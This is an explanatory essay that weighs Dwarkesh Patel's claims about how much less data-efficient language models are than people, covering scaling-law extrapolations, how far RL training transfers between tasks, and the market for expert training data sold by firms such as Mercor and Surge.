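One common objection, which Patel attributes to the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, is that evolution has trained people for billions of years, while a language model starts from random numbers. Patel replies that the genome is too small to hold the results. He gives its size as 3 gigabytes, of which 1 to 2 percent codes for proteins, while a frontier model takes up terabytes.

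Evolution can't have stored anything like a trained model in our genes, because the genome is too small. It has about 3 billion letters, and each holds 2 bits because there are four possible letters, for a total of about 750 megabytes. Wellesley College's *AI Learning Efficiency* gives a similar figure of 700 megabytes, and puts the memory needed for even a small model, with 8 billion parameters, at about 12 gigabytes.

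The genome could still have stored a very good way of learning, which takes much less space, just as the program that trains a language model is tiny compared with the model. Patel accepts this, conceding a good part of the objection, and suggests that evolution found the right settings and goals for the brain to learn from. People may learn quickly because of evolution, but what they inherited is closer to a training method than to training data, so giving a model more text wouldn't reproduce it.

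Patel also argues that evolution can't explain why models need so much data for each additional skill after pretraining, since an educated person doesn't need 100 professors to learn a new programming language. This is a better argument for his purposes because it concerns the data that companies are buying now. But it assumes that models need the equivalent of 100 professors, when they can often learn an unfamiliar programming library from its documentation.

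Another objection is that people learn from everything they see, hear and touch as well as from words. Patel puts this sensory data at tens to hundreds of billions of tokens by adulthood. At 100 billion, the ratio falls to between 100 and 1,000 for a model trained on 10 to 100 trillion tokens. But people who are born blind miss most of this data and are just as intelligent, so the data can't matter that much. Patel adds that deaf people probably take in far fewer than 200 million words, which would make the gap larger. That estimate seems doubtful for deaf children of fluent signers, who may see about as much language as other children hear.

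*Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* also rejects the sensory explanation, because most of what reaches the senses is repetitive. Someone who looks at a computer screen for an hour receives an enormous number of bits but learns little from most of them. The essay casts as much doubt on the idea that children learn faster because they choose what to learn. Choosing well could in theory save a lot of data, but children often choose to watch the same video hundreds of times.

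### Learning within a prompt

A fairer comparison might be between an educated person and a trained model when both face something new. A model can learn from examples or instructions in its prompt without any change to its parameters. One reader on the Dwarkesh Podcast website suggested that by this measure models already learn languages from much less data than people do.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* provides a direct test of sample efficiency. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar games without instructions, so a player has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public and took the median number of actions among those who completed each level. GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than this median on 96 percent of levels, and about half as many on average. Leaving out the people who gave up on a level makes the human standard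 harder to beat.

Before releasing the games, ARC Prize expected people to keep their lead on this measure. Its result is evidence against Patel's claim that a model needs a lot of data for each additional skill, at least for skills small enough to learn in one session.

Learning in a prompt has limits, though. Astra got these results in a setup that preserved its reasoning from one turn to the next. When it could carry forward only the notes it chose to write, its best score fell from 99.9 to 62.7 percent. Someone who learns a game usually still knows it the next day, whereas a model retains what it learned only through notes or further training. The games also have fixed rules and definite goals. Learning to be a good accountant takes years of varied cases, and nobody has shown that a model can learn the job from a prompt.

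### Would a larger model need less data?

Larger models learn more from each token. The human brain has roughly 100 trillion synapses, the connections between its cells, while Patel puts frontier models at around 5 trillion parameters. If a synapse is roughly equivalent to a parameter, which is very uncertain, the brain is about 20 times larger than these models. Perhaps a model with 100 trillion parameters would learn as efficiently as a person.

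Patel tests this with a formula from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. They trained more than 400 models and fitted an equation to the loss, or prediction error. People call it the Chinchilla law, after a model the team then trained to test its conclusions:

L = E + A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ

Here N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because text is not fully predictable. The parameter term, A/Nᵃ, is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and the data term, B/Dᵇ, is the extra loss from its limited training data.

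Training compute is proportional to N × D. With a fixed budget, a developer who makes the model 1 percent larger has to train it on 1 percent fewer tokens. This shrinks the parameter term by about a percent of itself and increases the data term by about b percent. At the best split, called the compute-optimal point, the two changes cancel:

a × parameter term = b × data term

With the published constants, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28, the parameter term is 0.28/0.34, or 0.82 times the data term. An infinitely large model would have no parameter term at all, so its data term could be 1.82 times as large for the same total loss. The data term grows slowly as data shrinks, so this allows a much larger cut in data:

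reduction in data = (1 + b/a)^(1/b) = 1.82^(1/0.28) ≈ 8.5

Patel rounds this up to 10. A model 20 times larger, the size of the brain on this crude count, would need only about 4.5 times less data. Both factors are far too small to close a gap of 50,000 or more.

The result doesn't depend much on the exact constants. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) reconstructed 240 of the original data points from a published chart and refitted the law. It found that the original fitting procedure had stopped too early and that rounding b to 0.28 had made the law's predictions worse. The new version fits the data better and gives a recommended ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter, which Hoffmann's team used for Chinchilla. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) fitted the law to different text, with a and b set equal.

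A more serious criticism concerns the form of the law, which treats size and data as independent. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, found that this assumption fails when a model is very large or very small for its data, which is exactly where Patel applies it. They raised the sum of the two terms to a further power, so that the benefit of more parameters depends on the amount of data. Two models still have the same loss when that sum is the same, so the formula for the reduction works with their constants too:

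| Constants | a | b | Reduction in data from infinite size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues, rounded | 0.34 | 0.28 | 8.5-fold |
| Hoffmann and colleagues, unrounded | 0.3392 | 0.2849 | 8.5-fold |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 0.3478 | 0.3658 | 7.1-fold |
| *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* | 0.353 | 0.353 | 7.1-fold |
| Videau and colleagues, four fits | 0.32 to 0.77 | 0.33 to 0.63 | 2.6- to 8.6-fold |

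How much data a larger model saves depends more on the starting ratio of tokens to parameters than on the scaling-law constants. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that developers deliberately train many small models on more text than is compute-optimal. Such a model's data needs would fall further if it were made larger. K2-Horizon's flagship was trained on about 640 tokens for each parameter in use, and with Besiroglu's constants, making it infinitely large would cut the data it needs roughly 65-fold. Patel's figures of 100 trillion tokens and 5 trillion parameters are closer to the optimum, at 20 tokens per parameter. Even after a 65-fold cut, K2-Horizon's model would need around 1,000 times as many words as a person.

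The law also predicts how well a model would do with a human amount of language. With Besiroglu's constants, an infinitely large model trained for one pass over 200 million words would predict text about as well as an ordinary model with 70 million parameters trained on 1.8 billion tokens. The 70-million-parameter model is less than a twentieth the size of GPT-2, and a model that small struggles to write a coherent page. People do much better with the same number of words, which supports Patel's conclusion that they learn in a different way.

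This is a long extrapolation, however. Hoffmann's largest models had about 16 billion parameters, and *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) reports that the law's predictions get worse the further they go beyond the compute used to fit it. *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* proposes that extremely large models could learn much like people do if developers trained them differently, with large adjustments on a small, varied dataset. This proposal is speculative, but the Chinchilla law can't rule it out, because the law describes models trained in the usual way.

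Loss is also an odd measure of what people learn. A reader on the Dwarkesh Podcast website objected that people would do far worse than language models at predicting the next token. If so, a person with 200 million words of experience never reaches a frontier model's loss, and the law can't be used to estimate how many tokens a model would need to match that person's reasoning. Another reader noted that a small fall in loss might greatly improve some ability, such as learning from a prompt. The calculation is good evidence that size alone won't make ordinary pretraining as efficient as a person, but weaker evidence about how much data a model needs to learn a particular skill.

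### Robots and cars

Patel's other comparisons involve physical skills. He says a person can learn to operate a humanoid robot by remote control within hours, while companies have collected millions of hours of demonstrations and still can't get robots to do complex, open-ended work.

Tests published in July 2026 fit this picture fairly well. In *Claude plays robotics*, Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026) gave language models control of several robots, mostly simulated. Models that moved a robot arm directly completed at most 5.5 percent of kitchen tasks, such as putting a plate on a stove. None got a humanoid to stand up from the floor. Models did much better when they gave instructions to a separate network that could already control walking or grasping.

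On simple control problems, newer models did about as well as older ones on the first try but usually improved more on later attempts, so they had become better at learning from a few trials.

In November, Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) tested this kind of learning on ten household and industrial tasks. Each model controlled a simulated humanoid and had five practice attempts per task. It then faced ten new scenes with different rooms and lighting, keeping only the notes and code it had written. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts.

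Five practice attempts are much closer to a person's few hours than to millions of hours of demonstrations. Patel's comparison therefore looks weaker than it did in June, at least for a model that has already learned a lot from other data. OpenAI may have included robot tasks in that data, and tasks are easier in simulation than in a real kitchen. But there is similar evidence in Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026), which ranks general language models first and second in its index of robot benchmarks, ahead of every system designed specifically for robots. Playground also reports that robots remain slow and that most tasks on real robots are still unsolved.

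Some physical skills still take a lot of practice to learn. According to Humanoids Daily's *Skild AI's S1 Learns Soccer* (2026), a system from the robotics company Skild AI learned soccer through more than 140 years of simulated play against itself, after drills based on human movements. That is over 300 times as much practice as a child gets by playing an hour a day for ten years, which is about 3,650 hours. Because the play was simulated, however, the extra practice used computing power rather than human effort.

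Patel compares a teenager's 20 hours of driving practice with the data used by Waymo and Tesla. He says that even if you count the teenager's first 16 years of life, the companies needed at least 1,000 to 10,000 times as much. Sixteen years contain about 90,000 waking hours, so his estimate implies between 90 million and 900 million hours of driving data.

The companies may not have needed all the data they used, and they want cars that drive much better than a new teenage driver. A car's network also has to run on a computer inside the car, which limits its size. Smaller networks generally need more data to reach a given standard, so part of the gap comes from the hardware. These factors explain only some of the difference between 20 hours and 90 million hours, but they mean the comparison exaggerates how much worse the learning method is.

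### Why inefficient training can still pay

A company has to teach a model a skill only once, and every copy then has it. Patel imagines a person who had to read every public repository on GitHub before becoming a competent programmer. Nobody would pay for that education, since the graduate could work on only one project at a time. But a company training a model can spread the same cost over billions of sessions.

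Suppose a company buys 5,000 office tasks at $1,000 each and spends another $5 million on the computing power to train a model on them. The skill the model learns costs $10 million, or one cent per session if customers use it a billion times. If the skill were a procedure that only one firm needed and used 1,000 times, each use would cost $10,000, and training an employee would be cheaper.

Patel therefore expects companies to earn a lot from common tasks with models that don't match human sample efficiency. When a reader complained that the field was obsessed with this weakness, he agreed that it made sense for companies to keep scaling up methods that work. He thinks the weakness matters more in jobs that present unfamiliar problems every day, including software engineering. In June he said he would bet that demand for human software engineers would be higher in 2028 than it was at the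 time.

Sample inefficiency also doesn't translate directly into demand for human data. Patel contrasts a student who practises a textbook problem once or twice with a model that makes hundreds or thousands of attempts at each task. The extra attempts add only to the cost of computing. The amount of expert work depends on how many different tasks the model needs, which in turn depends on how much training on one task helps with others.

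## Shallow generalisation: how far training on one task helps with others

Suppose an AI company buys several thousand tasks that teach a model to build pivot tables. If this training also makes the model better at filing expense reports, the company gets part of a second skill at no extra cost. Researchers call this effect transfer. Without it, the company has to buy separate tasks for expense reports.

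### What shallow generalisation is

A model generalises shallowly if training makes it much better at tasks close to the training tasks and little better at anything else. Testing for this requires measuring both the model's gain on a set of tasks (its score after training minus its score before) and the distance between those tasks and the training tasks. Generalisation is shallow when the gain is large at short distances but soon shrinks to nothing, or becomes a loss, as the distance grows.

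Memorisation is a more extreme failure than shallow generalisation. A model that generalises shallowly could fix leap-year bugs in other libraries without getting better at unrelated work such as network code. If it has only memorised the fix for the date library, it can repeat that fix but can't fix the same kind of bug anywhere else.

Shallow generalisation is different from low sample efficiency, which means that a model needs a lot of practice to learn a task. A model that needed 10,000 spreadsheet tasks to become competent would have low sample efficiency, but it would still generalise broadly if that training also made it good with every other kind of office software.

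A model's scores at one moment can show that its abilities are uneven, but not whether training on one task helped with another. A model that is superb at mathematics and poor at running a shop may have trained on a lot of mathematics and nothing about shops. Finding out whether the mathematics training helped requires comparing how well the model runs a shop before and after that training.

### Measuring the distance

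Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *The Generalization Spectrum*, built a test of this kind from 64 programming-contest problems. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model on the problems, once with RL and once by having it imitate worked solutions. They then tested it at five distances from the training problems. The table shows the share of problems the model solved on the first try. The examples in the table are invented and based on a training problem about coins.

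| Distance from training | Example | Before training | After RL | After imitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The training problem | Find the fewest coins that make a sum, in Python | 26% | 60% | 61% |
| Same problem, new language | The same, in C++ | 24% | 54% | 41% |
| Same calculation, new story | Find the fewest crates that make an exact load | 29% | 38% | 31% |
| Different problem, same type | Choose the most valuable items that fit in a bag | 24% | 33% | 19% |
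| Unrelated contest problem | Find the shortest way through a maze | 22% | 35% | 22% |

The team compared the two methods when both had learned the training problems about equally well. Otherwise, a method that had simply learned more would seem to generalise better.

RL raised scores by about 35 points on the training problems and 13 on unrelated ones, so more than a third of the improvement carried over. Imitation raised scores just as much on the training problems but not at all on unrelated ones, partly because the model had copied the style of the Python solutions too closely. After imitation, 17.6 percent of the model's C++ programs failed to compile, compared with 5.5 percent after RL.

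The experiment also shows that a model can learn the training problems faster but generalise less well. When the team added hints to the problems during RL, the model reached the same level on the training problems in 60 or 70 steps instead of 170. But it did worse than the model trained without hints on the two kinds of problem most distant from the training problems.

Even the unrelated problems came from programming contests, so they were far closer to the training problems than law is to programming. RL's advantage on distant problems also disappeared when the team trained on 256 problems instead of 64.

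### The argument from bespoke data

Many people who think that models generalise shallowly point to what AI companies buy. Their argument goes like this:

1. AI companies pay for data that teaches very specific skills, such as building a financial model in Excel.
2. They wouldn't pay for it if models could pick up those skills from other training.
3. Therefore, models generalise shallowly.

The AI researcher Beren Millidge made a version of this argument in August 2025, comparing the data industry to the expert systems of the 1980s. Programmers built those systems by interviewing specialists and writing down their knowledge as rules. Millidge argued that AI companies now do something similar when they pay experts to write out their reasoning for a model to copy. He concluded that models still lacked the core of learning that a truly general AI would need, though he pushed back his forecast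 for such an AI only slightly.

The comparison with expert systems describes the purchases well, but it assumes that training on one task rarely helps with others, which is disputed. A rule about blood infections in an expert system does nothing for any other kind of case, whereas a training example changes parameters that the model uses for everything, so it might help with other tasks.

Patel quoted Millidge's observation in the essay *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* and argued that if models will soon learn on the job, teaching them Excel in advance is pointless, and if they won't, general AI isn't near. He noted that people don't have to rehearse every program they might use before they start work. At the time he expected general AI to take another decade or two, an estimate he shortened in November 2026.

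Patel's best example comes from a dinner with a biologist and an AI researcher. The biologist's work included looking at slides and deciding whether a dot was a macrophage, a kind of immune cell, or only looked like one. The AI researcher said it would be easy to train a model to do that. Patel answers that each laboratory prepares its slides differently, that it isn't worth building a training pipeline for every small task in every laboratory, and that human workers are valuable because they don't need one.

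This argument is convincing for tasks that only one laboratory has, but much less so for Excel, where millions of customers can share the cost. Patel accepts that it makes sense to build in fluency with common tools such as browsers, but he thinks people underrate how much of most jobs is specific to one company.

The dilemma also leaves out two possibilities. A company that expects models to learn on the job in three years might still teach them Excel now, because the training would pay for itself within a year. Training on many specific tasks might also be how models learn to learn. A reader's comment on the essay suggested that training in enough varied environments could teach models to act in new situations, much as pretraining gave them common sense. If so, companies would need to buy a great many specific tasks to produce a model that can learn new ones without task-specific training.

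Patel anticipated part of this reply. He argued that a company wouldn't need to teach a model to make a consultant's slides if it wanted only to automate AI research and let the automated researchers solve the rest. He took this training as a sign that companies expect models to keep generalising poorly. But companies also need revenue while they do their research, and consultants will pay for a model that can make slides.

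In *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz responded to an earlier Patel essay by pointing out that people need long and expensive training too. An American doctor goes to college, then spends four years in medical school and, by Mowshowitz's count, four more as a resident. This usefully corrects the idea that people arrive ready to work, but it doesn't fully answer Patel, since a doctor who moves to a new hospital can usually learn its software without going back to school.

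### Other reasons to buy specific data

One reason a company may pay for more practice, even when a skill transfers well, is reliability. Suppose a spreadsheet job takes 20 steps, and a model that has practised only on other software gets each step right 98 percent of the time. It will finish 67 percent of jobs without a mistake. If practice with spreadsheets raises its success at each step to 99.8 percent, it will finish 96 percent of them without a mistake. Most customers would pay only for the model with spreadsheet practice, even though much of the first model's skill clearly transferred from other software.

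Training can also make a model faster. Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, trained a small model on easy tasks in BabyAI, a simple grid world. Its average number of turns fell from 10.8 to 4.2, and its output fell from 625 tokens to 161. The untrained model already succeeded at 62 percent of BabyAI tasks, so a company that looked only at success rates would miss much of the benefit.

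Companies also buy tasks that train skills they can sell. A founder told Barber and Denain that AI companies focus heavily on "what's valuable and what is quantifiable", and that office work is both. Another interviewee wanted tasks to resemble one another and draw on common skills. A buyer who chooses similar tasks is probably counting on some transfer between them.

The purchases rule out perfect transfer, because nobody would pay for practice that made no difference. But they don't show that generalisation is shallow, since they fit equally well with a model that learns almost nothing from related tasks and with one that learns most of a skill from them and needs practice for the rest.

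### The case for transfer

On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Greenblatt guessed that a random sample of the environments used to train Mythos would look very different from the way people use it. He thinks transfer, together with a small amount of realistic data, already makes up for this difference. He expects that training on a huge number of environments, in which a model has to work out what is going on, will produce a general ability to learn during a task.

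He estimated that a model asked to change a large, unfamiliar body of code can understand it in an hour about as well as a person could in a few weeks, though not as well as someone who has worked on it for two years. Older models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet perhaps reached the understanding a person would have after a day. These are impressions rather than measurements, but if they are roughly right, models have become much better at one kind of learning on the job.

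Patel replied that even very clever people are ineffective in fields they don't know, and that a bright new graduate put in charge of negotiating with Iran, for example, wouldn't know what to do. Greenblatt thought that a good generalist with some time to prepare would do fairly well, because most fields are shallower than mathematics or physics. He and Patel have different intuitions about whether skills from checkable work will carry over to work like persuading a president.

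Greenblatt also argues that Anthropic doesn't seem to have hired large numbers of mathematicians or cybersecurity experts to label data, yet its models keep getting better at both. This is decent evidence that a company can make progress without many paid experts, but weaker evidence of transfer, because a program can check many mathematical answers and many attempts to break into a computer. Anthropic could therefore have trained its models directly on thousands of such tasks that other models wrote.

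Mowshowitz rejects going through skills one at a time and asking whether companies have data for each. He argues that nobody had examples of an AI doing what current models can do before those models existed, so the models must have built their abilities from simpler pieces. That seems right, but a company still needs experiments to find out how well the pieces it already has will combine into the next skill.

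### From mathematics to other subjects

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, trained two copies of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model only on mathematics, one through RL and the other by imitating a larger model's solutions. The average score on four mathematics tests rose from 27.7 to 53.8 for the RL copy and 49.8 for the imitation copy. The RL copy also improved at programming, from 29.7 to 40.6, while the imitation copy fell to 21.9. On a test of following instructions, the RL copy barely changed, but the imitation copy dropped from 69.2 to 42.3.

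Whether reinforcement learning on one task helps with others depends on the model. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, trained a Qwen model and Google's Gemma on the same 48,000 mathematics problems. Both improved at mathematics, but on many other tasks one got better while the other got worse.

Cheng's team suggests that RL changes which strategies a model tends to use. In repeated attempts at the same question, Qwen used an average of 3.24 different approaches before the training and 2.66 after. The model should improve in other subjects where the approaches that work in mathematics also apply, and get worse in those that need approaches it now rarely uses. This would explain how two models that initially favour different strategies could learn the same mathematics but perform differently in other subjects, though the team compared approaches only in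 Qwen.

*Where and What to Reward?* (Yin, Fu and colleagues, 2026) compares RL training on mathematics with RL training on ordinary conversation. Each run trained a small Qwen model on 5,000 prompts of one kind or the other. A program checked the mathematical answers, and a reward model scored the conversations.

| Training | Mathematics | Programming | Conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6 | 58.5 | 4.3 |
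| Mathematics problems | 79.8 | 82.9 | 29.9 |
| Chat prompts | 79.2 | 82.3 | 61.2 |

Mathematics training and chat training each raised the programming score by 24 points, even though the mathematics problems involved almost no programming. The improvement therefore can't have come from anything special about mathematics. Both kinds of RL probably drew out programming ability that the base model already had. Yin and colleagues also found that most of the improvement in checkable subjects came within the first 1,000 prompts.

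Frontier companies have presumably made this easy first gain already, so experiments that start from a base model probably overstate how much more mathematics training would improve a frontier model's programming.

Training on mathematics improved conversation less than half as much as training on chat did. A language model judged the conversations, but a large gap remained on a second test that discounts length and formatting. This fits another founder's comment to Barber and Denain that mathematics tasks are easy to create but don't transfer as well to other abilities. If that is generally true, the low price of mathematics data partly reflects how little it improves other abilities.

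### From one environment to another

Transfer is weaker when a model has to act instead of answering a question. Xi and colleagues trained models with 3 and 7 billion parameters in one of five environments at a time, then tested them in all five. The environments were BabyAI, an online shop, a search tool, a household simulator and a game about making objects in Minecraft.

The models generalised very well from easy tasks to hard ones within an environment, but hardly at all between environments. Training the larger model only on easy shopping tasks raised its score on hard ones from 17.4 to 77.5. Across the ten training runs, scores rose by an average of 46 points in the training environment and about 3 points in the other four. The larger model generalised no better between environments than the smaller one, and its shopping score fell from 28.6 to 10.3 after training in BabyAI.

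Xi's team links the weak transfer to differences between tasks in what a model needs to know, what it sees and which actions it can take. Some of what the models learned was probably the right commands for one program. People learn such details too, but they can still use what they know about shopping online when they switch to a different shop.

Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026) at Meta also found losses in *Paying Less Generalization Tax*. A model with 8 billion parameters completed 34.4 percent of tasks in the same online shop before RL in the household simulator, and only 15.2 percent afterwards. Letting the model reason step by step during training helped protect its other abilities.

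Training on Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes around a grid, preserved the model's abilities on other tasks better than training in the more realistic household simulator, so realism wasn't what made an environment good for transfer. Liu and colleagues think Sokoban did better because it gives the model long descriptions to read and requires long plans. They had only four environments to compare, so they tested part of this idea directly by adding irrelevant details to the descriptions. After training on Sokoban with these details, the model completed 24.8 percent of the shopping tasks, compared with 15.0 percent without them, but this was still below its score before training.

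If this holds for larger models, a company that wants broad ability shouldn't pay much extra for a realistic copy of a website, though one would still be worth buying to serve customers who use that website.

### Training on more varied tasks

Training in a single environment is a harsh test of generalisation, because frontier companies train models in many. *Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents* (2026) distinguishes between making more attempts at the same tasks, adding tasks under the same rules, and adding environments with different rules. According to the paper, most AI agents train in a narrow set of environments, and their performance often collapses when the rules change. More training under the old rules might not fix this.

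Several experiments suggest that training in varied environments helps. Xi and colleagues found that models trained on a mixture of environments did well across all of them, and that training in one environment after another caused little forgetting. This shows that one model can learn many skills, but not that learning one skill helps with another. Zeng and colleagues provide better evidence of that, because training in more of their hand-built environments helped models in environments they had never seen.

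*EnvFactory* (2026) reports a similar improvement on unfamiliar tool-use tasks as the number of training environments rose from 50 to 75 and then to 85. The second increase helped less than the first, which the paper describes as diminishing returns. But the second increase added only 10 environments, compared with 25 in the first, so you would expect a smaller gain even without diminishing returns.

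*A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data* (2026) compares a model trained on 25,000 real programming-contest problems with one trained on 20,000 synthetic problems of four kinds. The second model did better on mathematics tests, which neither had trained for. The greater variety of its problems may be the reason, although the two sets also came from different sources.

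Variety in the examples a model imitates before RL also seems to matter. *Selecting Diverse SFT Traces Improves Post-RL Generalization* (2026) compares a model that imitated varied solutions with one that imitated solutions that resembled each other, after both went through the same RL. In environments missing from the imitation stage, the first model solved 16.9 percentage points more of the problems within eight attempts. RL did include those environments, so the result suggests that varied examples made the model better at learning from later practice, but it doesn't show how the model would perform in completely new environments.

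Practising many skills still doesn't teach a model one it hasn't practised. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* describes a model that learned to organise one-dimensional data, such as a list of numbers. This training helped little when the data had several dimensions and the model needed operations it had never practised. It also helped only modestly when the original problems were written in everyday language, much like the new stories in Zhang and colleagues' test.

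All of these experiments used small models, and most of the training runs were short. They show that shallow generalisation is common and that variety reduces it, but they can't show how much of it remains in a model trained on many thousands of environments.

### Research mathematics and protein design

In November 2026, a proof found with AI settled the Riemann hypothesis, a question about prime numbers that had been open since 1859. No such proof existed for a model to memorise, so this was real generalisation to a problem far harder than those used in training. The subject was much closer to the training, since companies had been training models on mathematics for years. Xi and colleagues found the same pattern on a far smaller scale, where training on easy tasks helped a lot with hard ones in the same environment.

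In an August conversation with Greenblatt, Patel said that AI had produced impressive answers to specific questions but no major new theory comparable to topology or group theory. Greenblatt thought that models had managed "baby's first new theory", such as an interesting construction or an unfamiliar way of seeing a problem, and would progress from there. The later Riemann result makes Greenblatt's view look stronger. But proving someone else's conjecture is different from inventing a field, which nobody can write a grader for in advance.

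Protein design is a better test of transfer between subjects, because specialised biology models usually do this work. OpenAI reported in November 2026 that its general-purpose GPT-6 models could design new proteins by reasoning and writing code. In laboratory tests, about 11 percent of the designs attached to their target molecules, according to UA.News. GPT-6 did not produce this result alone, because specialised models helped supply the sequences and choose the candidates.

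OpenAI may have trained GPT-6 on protein-design tasks. If so, its result would show that a general model can learn a specialist's skill from suitable data, which Patel has never denied. If GPT-6 had learned only from general text, programming and mathematics, the result would be an impressive case of transfer to a distant field. But the model was presumably also trained on many biology papers, so even without protein-design tasks it would have started with a lot of relevant human text.

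### What undisclosed training data hides

In protein design and other fields, people outside the frontier companies have trouble measuring transfer because they can see the test but not the training tasks, and so can't tell how far apart the two are. When a new model is better at tax law, training on other subjects may have helped, or the company may have bought 2,000 tax problems to train it on.

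Patel and Greenblatt try to get around this with indirect evidence, Patel by looking at what companies buy and Greenblatt by looking at which experts they don't seem to hire. Neither kind of evidence shows how a model performs on a task it wasn't trained on. A company can buy data for a skill the model would have gained from other training anyway, and it can train a model on cybersecurity without hiring anyone who works in the field.

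New tests only partly show how far training generalises. A company could not have trained a model on the exact games in ARC-AGI-3 before they existed, but it could have trained the model on hundreds of similar games. A high score would then show transfer from those games to new ones, which might differ from them a lot or very little.

The companies could run a much better test. On the podcast, Greenblatt mentioned holding out some tasks from training to see whether other training improved performance on them. A company could train one model without tasks from one kind of software, such as accounting programs, and a second model with those tasks included. If the first model did nearly as well as the second on accounting tasks, the accounting data would be adding little more than extra reliability. If the first model did no better on them than before training, Patel would be right that the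 skill needs its own data. No frontier company appears to have published such a comparison.

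## What the market for human data shows about progress

AI companies don't publish the comparisons that would show how much paid data helps, but reporters and analysts have uncovered some of what the companies spend on it. Patel argues that companies wouldn't pay so much for expert data unless it was worth a lot to them. Greenblatt replies that they pay far more for computing power.

### The companies that sell human data

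Mercor, the best-documented seller, started in 2023 as an AI hiring platform. It now recruits lawyers, doctors, engineers and other specialists to train and test models. According to financial documents seen by The Information, Mercor's gross revenue was $614 million in the first half of 2026, 70 percent more than in all of 2025. About 91 percent came from companies that develop AI models. Mercor has told investors that its top customers include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

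Gross revenue includes the money Mercor passes on to its contractors, which is about two thirds of the total according to *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese summary of the same report. Mercor therefore kept roughly $205 million for the half-year. The contractors' share, about $410 million, would pay for 4.1 million hours of work at $100 an hour, or six months of full-time work by about 4,000 people. Mercor says more than 5 million experts in its network are getting paid to train models. If so, they earned an average of $82 each over those six months, and most of them must do very little of the work.

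*Mercor raises $750M at $20B valuation* (Riley, 2026) reports that Mercor's annualised revenue (a month's revenue multiplied by 12) passed $2 billion in June, according to its chief executive, Brendan Foody. In November, Foody announced in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* (2026) that investors had put in $750 million at a valuation of $20 billion, twice that of October 2025. Some of the money went to employees selling their shares.

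Other data companies disclose less. Contrary Research, the research arm of an investment firm, has collected figures for most of the companies below, but the figures come from different dates and some are gross revenue.

| Company | Original business | Yearly revenue | Basis of the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mercor | Matching people with jobs | $2 billion | Gross, annualised, June 2026 |
| Surge AI | Labelling data | $1.2 billion | Revenue in 2024 |
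| Scale AI | Labelling data | about $1 billion | Annual rate, reported in February 2026 |
| Handshake | Connecting students with employers | $1 billion | Gross, annualised, 2026, data business only |
| micro1 | Recruiting experts | $500 million | Gross, annualised, August 2026 |
| Turing | Matching companies with programmers | about $300 million | Annual recurring revenue |

These add up to about $6 billion a year, close to willdepue's estimate of roughly $7 billion for the whole market. Patel's description of a "deca-billion-dollar data industry" on the Dwarkesh Podcast looks too high for one year of vendors' revenue, although several years of spending would easily reach it.

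Estimates of Surge's revenue vary. In July 2025, SiliconANGLE (2025) cited a Reuters report that Surge had revenue of more than $1 billion a year, was profitable and wanted to raise money at a valuation of $15 billion. *Edwin Chen's Surge AI Helps Tech Giants Pursue AGI* (Moreau, 2026) puts its 2025 revenue at $1.4 billion, while Kourabi and Patel believed in January 2026 that it was closer to $1 billion a year. On any of these figures, Surge has grown much more slowly than Mercor.

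Scale AI lost several of its biggest customers in 2025. Palazzolo and Weinberg report in *The Little-Known Startup That Has Surged Past Scale AI* that Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49 percent of the company that June. Meta also hired Scale's chief executive. OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and xAI then ended their contracts with Scale. Kourabi and Patel say that AI companies didn't want Meta to have access to the data they valued most.

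Scale had a record year and reached an annual rate of a billion dollars, according to Heath (2026), in *Scale's new CEO on life after the $14.5 billion Meta deal*, although most people had expected it to collapse. Scale AI (2026) attributes the record to more than $1 billion in new business "across both our data and applications businesses". Since that total includes software applications, it is a poor measure of demand for human data. In July 2026, Scale hired a former Google Cloud executive as CEO. Axios (2026), in *Scale AI taps former Google Cloud executive as new CEO*, interprets this as a sign that the company no longer sees itself mainly as a data company.

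### From crowd workers to experts to environments

When AI companies mostly wanted simple labels, a data company needed a large crowd of cheap workers. Later, AI companies wanted people who could correct a contract or write a medical rubric, which favoured data companies that already had lists of qualified candidates. Handshake had spent a decade building a recruiting network, which now reaches 18 million students and graduates, before it began selling data in 2025. Its data business reached $1 billion in gross annualised revenue the following year. micro1 went from $100 million to $500 million in eight months, having raised only about $42 million from investors since its founding.

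These companies grew so fast that experts can't have been very hard to find. Consistent with this, a founder told Barber and Denain that managing experts and checking their work is harder than recruiting them.

More recently, demand has moved towards environments. By August 2026 Surge was marketing them as its biggest product. In July Mercor bought Deeptune, a New York startup that had spent two years recreating hundreds of business applications for models to practise in. In *Mercor buys Deeptune to build training environments for AI agents*, Riley (2026) quotes Foody as saying that "the constraint has shifted to the environments themselves". Foody had a financial interest in this claim, since he was announcing the purchase of Deeptune and had invested his own money in it four months earlier.

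These environments still require work from experts. Deeptune supplies the imitation software, while Mercor's contractors write the tasks and the checks. The software can be the cheaper part. Kourabi and Patel report that OpenAI bought copies of hundreds of websites at about $20,000 each. At that price, 500 copies would cost $10 million, which is a small sum for OpenAI and less than Mercor takes in over three days at its June rate.

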